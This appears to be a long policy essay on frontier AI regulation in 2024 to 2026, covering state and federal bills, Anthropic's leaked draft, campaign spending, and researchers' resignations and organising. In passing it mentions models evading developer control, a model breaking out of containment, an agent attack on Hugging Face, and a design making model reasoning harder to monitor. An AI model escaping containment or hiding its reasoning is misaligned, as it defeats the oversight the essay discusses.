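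But Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary, which considerably weakens his case against regulation. Hardly anyone has consented to be replaced. A government that stopped a handful of companies from imposing a successor on eight billion people would be protecting the principle he endorses. He could answer that governments impose things on people too, but that would return him to his argument about tyranny.

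Some utilitarians reach a similar view for a different reason. They count the welfare of every conscious being equally, so a future full of happy AIs could be worth as much as one full of happy people. Even on that view, the death of everyone now alive would be a terrible harm. Nobody knows whether such AIs would be conscious, and if they weren't, no one would be left to benefit from the future they built.

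### How common these views are

No survey described so far asked researchers about any of these four arguments, so the share who hold each one is unknown. In the fourth AI Impacts round, at least 17% put the risk at 10% or more and didn't choose a slower pace, if the same people answered the questions on risk and pace. That group may include people who hold any of the four views, but also people who think the benefits are worth the risk. Some of them may favour regulation that wouldn't slow AI down.

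Fear of tyranny is common. In the 2023 round, 73% of respondents thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure doesn't show how many respondents feared regulators, and Lazar and colleagues show that the same fear can lead people to want more rules. The only evidence on the arguments about foreign rivals and defence comes from individuals, such as Cottier, who worried about reckless countries but still favoured delay.

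The view that replacement would be acceptable is probably rare, though the evidence is mostly impressions. Patel told Sutton that most people he had interviewed held quite different views. Sun called a similar attitude niche among the people she met. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell said that some people want to get rid of humans. He disagreed, and suggested that the audience could take a vote. An anonymous vote among frontier company staff would be much more informative, since few people are likely to admit such a view to a colleague or a journalist.

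## Who should have the power to stop a company

Ball and Tegmark were mostly arguing about laws that nobody had drafted. When legislators write a specific bill, people and companies that have warned of catastrophe have to decide whether they want it, given its drawbacks and loopholes. Several have opposed or weakened such bills, and others have changed sides within a year or two.

### California's vetoed bill

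State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Under the final version, a developer had to:

- write a safety plan and follow it
- be able to shut down every copy of the model that it controlled
- hire an outside auditor each year
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours
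- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack costing at least $500 million.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules and ask a court for an injunction.

Altman told the US Senate a year before the final vote on California's SB 1047 that the government should license the most capable models. But OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should be federal and that the bill could drive talent out of the state. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including a narrower power to sue before any harm had happened, and got many of them. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Two former OpenAI researchers, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed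 it when there was an actual bill.

Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so although it is reasonable to prefer federal rules, the choice in practice was between SB 1047 and nothing. On 9 September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign the bill, some of them publicly contradicting their own employers. They thought companies could feasibly test their strongest models for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards.

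Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar criticism, that a fixed threshold could come to cover routine development while missing small models trained by better methods. This is a good objection to the threshold. The obvious remedy is to let a regulator change it, but most of the bill's opponents wanted officials to have less discretion.

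### State laws after the veto

Later state bills relied more on disclosure and less on liability. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before the final vote, and the law has no provision for ordering a company to stop. Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53's "measure of legislative restraint", according to AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*.

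Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, as KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed up to European or federal arrangements instead. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both companies welcomed it but said they wanted a federal law.

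OpenAI moved further in 2026 and now accepts some state rules, but it tends to prefer milder versions. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California, partly under pressure from its own researchers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI objected to the frontier AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supported, and suggested something like the Illinois bill instead.

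CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares these bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest ones failed while modest ones that match industry practice became law. Most leading companies were already publishing safety reports when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so complying with it took little extra effort. A company's support for such a law is weak evidence that it would accept a law that made it stop.

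States may not need a new law to stop a company, because their courts can already issue injunctions. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. They also want the court to bar the creation of models capable of recursive self-improvement until OpenAI can ensure that such models will be aligned with human values. If the court granted these requests, it would impose something close to a moratorium on one company.

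### Preemption and the June shutdown

Whether states keep such powers depends on Congress. In 2025 a budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state rules aimed at AI. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic lobbied against the ban when most technology companies were courting the new administration, and that White House staff came to see the company as an obstacle. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

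The Trump administration kept trying to preempt state AI laws. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption* contains a November 2025 draft that would set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. The draft blames supporters of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws such as California's.

The administration's relations with Anthropic got much worse in 2026. It banned the company from the Pentagon in February, and Anthropic went to court. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) lists employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, among its supporters. On 12 June the government used export controls to force two of Anthropic's most advanced models offline. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Anthropic said afterwards that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent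 process.

Two days before the shutdown, Anthropic had asked for a federal power to block dangerous models. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* named biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as risks, and said automated AI research could amplify all three. OpenAI had published its own federal plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan described preemption of state law in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors its safeguards would need. If Congress had enacted the plan as written, states would have lost their powers before a working federal system existed.

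Congress was also writing bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a 269-page House draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework so far but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's core on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. The act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were working on another bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quotes sources who considered it the only one with a chance of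 passing before 2027.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress its own draft bill. The bill put the June proposals into legal language. It would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by independent evaluators.

The draft's procedure for stopping a model would work like this:

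1. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk has 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the Department of Commerce.
2. The Commerce Secretary personally approves a detailed case, explaining how the model could cause a catastrophe and when, and why nothing less restrictive would prevent it.
3. The case has to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
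4. A judge of the federal district court in Washington, DC, decides the case afresh, without deferring to the Secretary's judgement.
5. The order expires after 45 days. To renew it, the government has to prove the whole case again.

No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that a model likely to kill only a few people would escape regulation. That overstates the problem, because the threshold applies only to stop orders. The bill's other duties would still apply, and companies would remain liable for smaller harms.

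The word "imminent" is a bigger difficulty for anyone worried about extinction. A model that was about to help terrorists kill 60 people next week would probably qualify. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, isn't sure that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would qualify, even though it would kill 800 million people in expectation, because the draft defines an imminent danger as "present or impending". A government would also find it very hard to say when or how a model might escape control, since it would probably do so in a way nobody had foreseen.

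The 45-day limit makes a long halt difficult. Keeping a model offline for a year would take nine consecutive orders, because eight would cover only 360 days. If the court granted the first order and had a 90% chance of granting each renewal, the halt would have a 43% chance of lasting the year. The real chance may be higher, because a judge who had already accepted the evidence would probably accept it again. The limit would also force a president who had shut down a company out of spite to defend the decision every six weeks.

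Anthropic's June framework was looser about timing, since it defined a catastrophic risk as one that was "foreseeable and material", which doesn't require the danger to be close. The draft's grounds for a halt also leave out automated AI research, one of the four concerns in the June policy and the subject of much of Amodei's September essay. The government would have to wait until that research produced a model that threatened to cause one of the three listed disasters.

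### What states would lose

The draft would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents. This would make most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law unenforceable.

It also lists state actions that would "suspend the development, deployment, or internal use" of a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. The leaked text doesn't connect that list to the clause overriding state law, apparently because of a drafting error, so as written, states would keep the power to take these actions. Wiblin finds it hard to see why the list is there unless Anthropic meant to remove that power. If the text were corrected to remove it, California couldn't halt a model that its whole government expected to kill everyone in the state, and would have to rely on the Commerce Secretary to go to court.

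Nathan Calvin, the advocate whose accusations against Anthropic later drew a reply from Amodei, was "viscerally angry" at parts of the draft. He argued that it would replace state courts' power to restrain dangerous companies with an absurdly demanding federal test, leaving people less protected than they are now. The draft would tell judges to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, but doesn't tell them to consider the harm of letting the model run. Soares and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, agreed that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law. Hashim added that Anthropic had always justified staying at the frontier partly by the influence it would gain in Washington, and that it was using that influence on this bill.

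Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In a longer comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because its emergency power to stop a model was harder to use and it gave regulators almost no power to write new rules. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it had said that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

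Bullock also saw improvements, including evaluators who work continuously and have better access to information. But the government would only register these evaluators, not license them, and companies could choose and pay them. He expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The government would then rely for warnings on evaluators whose income comes from the companies they monitor.

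### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal policy team, said in a long published reply that the draft was a starting point for discussion and left out ideas, such as pacing, that the company hadn't yet worked out how to put into law. He also said the figures of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law. They do appear in SB 53, where they define the catastrophic risks that companies have to plan for and report on. In the draft they would limit when a court could stop a model, and thresholds that are sensible for planning and reporting may be too high for stopping a model in an emergency.

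He also pointed out that the draft had changed since the summer's incidents. It would now let a court halt a model's use inside the company, and would require a report whenever a model broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems. Mowshowitz agrees that the power over internal use is a big improvement. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less than $1 billion in damage, but because the test concerns the risk of future harm, the government could have argued that the same agents might soon do something much worse.

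Cimino compared the power to stop a model with emergency powers over unsafe workplaces and chemicals. He wanted courts to guard against abuse without making the power so hard to use that nobody ever used it. Mowshowitz replied that in a workplace emergency a court can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He thinks frontier AI needs at least that strong a power, and that the government should stop the model first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI accidents can't be undone.

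Distrust of the executive explains much of the draft. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was terrified of giving the executive branch flexible power to stop it. Bullock thought someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit the powers that a hostile president could most easily abuse. Wiblin sympathised too, because he thought some officials would use any discretion they had to extract political concessions from Anthropic while ignoring dangerous research.

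I would be odd to dismiss this fear after the June shutdown. But it supports only half of the bill.

This is a reason to limit what the federal executive can do, but not to take the same power away from states. Cimino also says the bill would leave export controls in place, so the government could apparently still use them as it did in June.

Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general take cases to the same court. To illustrate the benefits and drawbacks with invented numbers, suppose each office has a 50% chance of acting in a real emergency and a 20% chance each year of bringing an unjustified case. Suppose also that the offices decide independently, and that the court grants 90% of justified requests and 10% of unjustified ones.

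| | Commerce Secretary alone | Secretary and five attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a real emergency leads to a halt | 45% | 89% |
| Chance of at least one unjustified halt in a year | 2% | 11% |

If a real emergency has a 1% chance each year, the extra offices would cause more than 20 unjustified halts for every additional emergency they stopped. Someone who expects such an emergency to cause extinction should readily accept that, since an unjustified halt lasts 45 days, but someone who shares Ball's doubts about the danger might not.

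Cimino's best argument for preemption is that some members of Congress won't vote for an AI law unless it limits other regulation, so a company that wants any federal law may have to accept some limits. Anthropic had said in June that Congress should override state law only with a regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the draft failed that test. Mowshowitz thought the timing was poor as well, because an election likely to favour regulation was less than three weeks away. Democrats won it, which suggests that Anthropic was offering more than it needed to.

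*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 20 October the company had promised to revise the bill. Cimino said the new wording would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its own model. He also promised work on stricter incident reporting and on preventing companies from shopping for lenient evaluators. None of this would let a state order a halt. Amodei went further in a November essay, proposing that states be free to exceed federal law in many areas, but the wording of a revised bill will matter more than the essay.

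### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and the six company heads signed on 29 September is much weaker than Anthropic's draft. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. If an auditor warns that a model is dangerous and the board releases it anyway, the accord gives nobody the power to overrule the board.

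| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who could halt a model under it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | A California court, at the attorney general's request |
| SB 53 | In force | Nobody, though states' general powers remain |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | The federal government |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Secretary's request |
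| White House accord | Signed | The company itself |

The accord may still be useful if companies get into the habit of admitting auditors before a law requires it. But it also gives officials and executives a reason to say that no law is needed. A promise without a penalty does little to change companies' incentives, and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Mother Jones in July that she didn't expect the risks to be addressed unless something changed those incentives.

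### Campaign money

Companies and their executives also try to influence who writes the laws. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Brockman. It says it wants a single national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress.

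Brockman and his wife gave the group $25 million in 2025. He had planned to give another $25 million but dropped the idea in September 2026, after some researchers had openly criticised the group, according to Curi. Two months later he and Altman proposed limits on superintelligence. Under the proposal, developers would set the limits themselves, which makes it easier to reconcile with the gift.

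Meta put $65 million into politics and then withdrew $25 million of it before the midterms, according to a report that Mowshowitz quotes. He takes the withdrawal as a sign that opposing regulation had become less attractive, though Meta may have had other reasons.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, run the group, and it works with super PACs that back candidates of both parties. The group doesn't have to name all its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much of its money comes from people who fear extinction. Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones.

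### Are the warnings self-serving?

Critics have long said that AI companies talk about extinction to get rules that suit them. When Amodei opposed the ten-year ban on state regulation in 2025, the magazine Reason made this charge against him, arguing that Anthropic would face less competition if the ban failed. Sixteen months later, others accused Anthropic of serving itself by proposing to override state laws. Either accusation could be right, but because critics have made the same charge over opposite positions, they need better evidence than the position itself.

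The charge combines two claims, that the warnings are insincere and that companies shape the resulting rules to their own advantage. The evidence for insincerity is weak. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By late 2023, when OpenAI had a successful product and far more to gain from favourable rules, he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct. If the warnings were mainly a way to win regulation, we would expect him to have made them stronger as OpenAI grew.

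The heads of the largest technology companies also had an interest in keeping out small competitors, yet most of them played down the danger. In 2016 Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he wasn't at all worried about AGI. Much of the industry's political money has gone to groups that resist regulation.

When a large company profits from regulation, it is usually because only large companies can afford to comply. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but 20% for one earning $100 million. Anthropic's framework would exempt the smaller company because, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose AI research budget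 exceeds $1 billion. A company that had just reached $500 million would pay 4% of its revenue, which would be a burden but probably wouldn't keep it out of the market.

There is much better evidence that companies shape the rules. Curi reports that they now regard some regulation as inevitable and concentrate on making it as favourable as possible. OpenAI asked for licences and then opposed SB 1047. Anthropic's draft would have protected the company from a hostile administration and a patchwork of state laws, both of which it has good reason to fear, while making the emergency power hard to use. A person can sincerely fear extinction and still underestimate the danger from their own company. That may be more common than lying, and a law has to guard against it just as much.

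Anthropic's record also contains evidence in its favour. Amodei says the company wanted a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, and it supported that law when doing so was politically risky. Its campaign against the 2025 ban on state rules angered an administration that later did it real harm. However, the laws it supported mostly required things it already did.

Future bills could provide a better test:

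| Would support the charge | Would count against it |
|---|---|
| A company backs strict rules in public and weaker ones in private | It asks for the same rules in both |
| It supports only rules that it already follows | It supports a rule that would delay its own next model |
| It wants to override state laws before a strong federal law exists | It accepts state powers to halt a model until then |
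| It drops its support when it falls behind its rivals | It keeps asking for the same law whether it is ahead or behind |

The leaked draft counts against Anthropic on the first and third of these. The second is the most demanding, and Anthropic would meet it if it lobbied for a bill that contained the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has called for.

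## Whether staff change more by staying or by leaving

Some of the pressure on companies to accept such a law comes from their own employees, who can object from inside or resign. These choices are usually called voice and exit, after the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice means complaining in the hope of improving an organisation, and exit means leaving one that is getting worse. Managers listen more closely to someone who might leave, but the people who care most are often the first to go, and the organisation then loses its best critics.

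Hirschman also saw that exit works differently when the harm reaches everybody. Someone who switches toothpaste brands no longer has to deal with the old one, but a researcher who leaves an AI company still lives in the world that the company might endanger. The researcher's choice is therefore between objecting from inside and objecting from outside. People who think helping to build superintelligence is wrong in itself would quit even if nobody listened, but anyone hoping to have an effect needs to know whether staying or leaving changes more.

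OpenAI used to make objecting from outside difficult. Until May 2024 it asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and people who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused when he left that spring, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up such agreements, set up anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and not punish people who went public after those channels had failed. OpenAI had already changed its agreements by then, so Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage are more likely to have caused that change than the letter.

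### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays his interview with the Wall Street Journal. He found its safety efforts sincere but came to think that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the industry slowed down together.

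Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints a long Turkish translation of the posts in which he resigned on 8 September 2026. They make several separate claims:

- AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, and progress isn't slowing.
- Many executives and senior researchers fear the worst in private but choose their words carefully for the press.
- Many people at OpenAI haven't taken the risk in. People at Anthropic understand it well, but they race because they expect nobody else to act responsibly.
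- A private company has no business taking this gamble.
- The attack on Hugging Face has made a pacing agreement between American companies more feasible. Preventing a global race may take costlier steps, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was no match for the competitive pressure (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), though he did not call it fake. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but he expected a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. His testimony is therefore good evidence of what his colleagues believed, but it doesn't document any wrongdoing at Anthropic.

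He also didn't tell everyone else to leave. He ended by asking researchers whether they should keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions, and they can only make such demands of their current employer.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest, so he gave them up. He said this meant he had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but the slowdown he wants would probably lower their value too. Giving up the Anthropic shares is a good reason to think he was sincere, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

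Within a day or so, Hubinger said he was correct, and added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads research on scalable oversight at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. According to Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*, he attributed their decision to continue to commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible rivals would build it otherwise. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) adds that Marks thought concern tends to rise with seniority. This is one insider's impression, but no survey has measured the pattern.

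A New York Times report in The Irish Times describes staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussing the posts in office channels and encrypted chats. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he feared AI would kill everyone. People can easily dismiss someone who quits as disgruntled, but this is much harder when the head of alignment, who is staying, agrees with him.

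### The response in Congress

Four days after the resignation, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate, presumably Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar, to support the same legislation. But Thune had said in late July that he had been working on that bill "for quite a while", according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Several other apparent results of the resignation also have earlier origins.

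| In the days after the resignation | What had happened earlier |
|---|---|
| Cruz spoke on television about a bill on catastrophic risks | He, Thune and Klobuchar were already writing it |
| Newsom signed a law on independent AI auditors | The legislature had already passed it |
| Sanders and Casar called for a ban on superintelligence | Common Dreams dates their joint effort to the week before |
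| Representative Ted Lieu urged Congress to pass his "kill switch" bill | He had already introduced it |
| Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Van Hollen demanded information from OpenAI | Both cited the attack on Hugging Face in July |

Lawmakers were probably responding to Coxon as well as to the attack, as Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* suggests. Reuters found that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by AI company staff, and included members of Congress who rarely say much about AI. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action that week. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Sanders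 arranged a bipartisan briefing for senators.

The resignation must have caused much of this attention, because so many people spoke within three days and so many of them named the warnings as their reason. Its effect on legislation is less clear. The House had four working days left before the election, and the Speaker planned to spend some of them on a bill about data centres. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and thought extreme predictions undermined the people who made them. The lawmaker did support a special committee, because it would save their own staff from having to learn about AI.

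Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won, and they have since won. What the new Congress does about a committee will be a better measure of Coxon's influence than members' posts in September, although by then others will also be able to claim some credit.

### Robinson's departure

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in late September after three and a half years and explained why in an *Atlantic* essay that Zvi quotes at length. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 major launches and the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Robinson wrote that frontier companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He wanted companies to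 hire such people, and to develop the science of making models choose safely when nobody is watching before building much more capable ones.

Zvi notes that Robinson isn't especially worried about extinction. Robinson's criticism therefore doesn't depend on a high p(doom), and it may persuade people who weren't persuaded by Coxon's. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called its core "substantial and correct".

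Robinson's career is also evidence of the limits of speaking up from inside. Few employees had more influence on the company's written safety rules, and he still concluded that its culture was too careless. But now that he has left, he no longer writes the safety reports, and his successor may be less frank. His resignation appears to have caused far less reaction than Coxon's, as one would expect if part of the impact of Coxon's came from its novelty. OpenAI also dismissed three other safety researchers within days, so it would be hard to tell which event caused any later change.

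### Why companies listen

Curi attributes researchers' influence mainly to their scarcity. Very few people can improve the most advanced models, and in 2025 companies competing for the best of them offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. These researchers' perks include favourable vesting schedules, which mean they lose less money by leaving, and wide freedom to disparage rivals and give their views on the AI race online. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

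Researchers and other employees say they helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI says its positions depend on what it sees in its own technology, and Axios's sources point out that executives were also adapting to a political backlash. All three pushed in the same direction at the same time, so we can't tell from the change of policy which mattered most.

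The California audit law is a particularly weak example of staff influence. According to Reuters, OpenAI announced its support for the bill at around the time Newsom's office announced that he had signed it. Researchers may have changed their employer's mind, but too late to affect the law. Brockman's cancelled donation of $25 million is somewhat better evidence, because researchers had objected to the group that was due to receive it, though he may still have had other reasons.

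The clearest success for internal protest in the technology industry came in 2018, when Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The head of its cloud business reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone that the protest influenced the decision. However, the campaign did not settle Google's policy on military work. Andrias reports in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that in April 2026 more than 600 Google employees were again asking the company to refuse classified military work.

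Scarcity probably protects some researchers much more than others. A company may fall behind its rivals if it loses the inventor of a better training method, while losing someone who argues for caution may even help it move faster in the short run. The bargaining power may also not last. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander urges AI employees to act soon, because recursive self-improvement could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027.

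### Coalitions, unions and a conditional stoppage

Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to help workers jointly hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin encouraged people considering leaving to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Alexander says the coalition is already supporting interested employees and looking into other ways to organise them. His contacts refer people to Psst, a non-profit that gives technology workers legal advice, if they would rather quit or blow the whistle.

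Google DeepMind staff in Britain decided in May 2026 to unionise, partly because Google was supplying AI to armed forces. This is the most formal staff effort at a frontier company, but extinction risk wasn't the stated motive. A union formed over military contracts might later demand slower AI development, or its members might disagree about whether to.

Alexander proposes going further than a letter, by making a strike at one company conditional on what happens at another. Suppose OpenAI orders its researchers to adopt a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise build it first. The OpenAI researchers would ask Anthropic's researchers whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If they said yes, both groups could refuse to build it, and neither company would have to fear falling behind the other.

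In the earlier game between two companies, slowing was the better choice only if the rival was more than 60% likely to slow as well. If OpenAI's leaders think there is a 50% chance that Anthropic will avoid the new design, they will build it. If a credible strike threat at Anthropic raises that chance to 70%, avoiding the design becomes the better choice for OpenAI, even without an agreement between the companies. In the version where racing alone is worth 12, reassurance about the rival wouldn't be enough. OpenAI's own researchers would have to strike too, to make racing worth less.

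Nobody knows how many staff would stop work. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, estimated that the signatories of the July statement on pacing made up about 8–10% of frontier company staff, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Signing that statement was far easier than stopping work. A small group could still matter if it included people the project couldn't do without. But Alexander acknowledges that Meta or a Chinese company might build the design anyway.

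### What the law protects

Alexander is right that employees don't need an official union to gain legal protection. The National Labor Relations Act, the main American law on organising, protects private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection". In 1962 the Supreme Court applied it to seven workers without a union who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

The purpose of the action matters more. Employees can campaign on political questions that affect them as workers. In 1978 the court protected a union newsletter that discussed a right-to-work law and the minimum wage, but it warned that some causes could be too weakly linked to employees' interests to be protected. Alexander's best example, recursive self-improvement, passes this test fairly easily because it threatens AI researchers' own jobs. Whistleblower protection and the staffing of safety teams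 probably pass too. A demand to avoid a particular model design seems much less likely to pass. In a 1981 case about what employers must bargain over, the court listed "product type and design" among the decisions that affect employment only indirectly. Alexander notes that even the end of the world probably wouldn't count as a workplace issue, because it would do just as much damage outside the workplace.

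He leaves out several limits that matter for AI companies:

- The act doesn't cover supervisors, or managers who help to set company policy. Some of the most influential researchers lead teams and may have no protection.
- Employees who refuse one project while drawing full pay for the rest of their work are usually engaged in a partial strike, which the act doesn't protect. Researchers who refused only to build the new design could therefore be at risk even if their cause qualified.
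- In 1953 the court let a television station fire technicians who had publicly attacked the quality of its broadcasts without mentioning their labour dispute. A post calling an employer's product deadly could meet the same objection.

The law protects strikers more than he suggests when he says a company can replace them and then fire them because their jobs are filled. A company can hire permanent replacements in an ordinary strike, but the strikers remain employees and have a claim to suitable jobs that open up later. California also bars employers from using the threat of dismissal to control their workers' political activity, which may help people who campaign for a bill.

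These rights are hard to enforce. Andrias, who teaches at Columbia Law School, says employers often fire organisers illegally and face almost no penalty. The usual remedy is back pay minus whatever the worker has since earned elsewhere, so a star researcher who found an equally good job within a week would get almost nothing. Alexander and Andrias agree that the workers' real strength is the cost of replacing them. British law would govern a strike at DeepMind in London. It protects only disputes wholly or mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work, so it might not protect a strike purely against military contracts.

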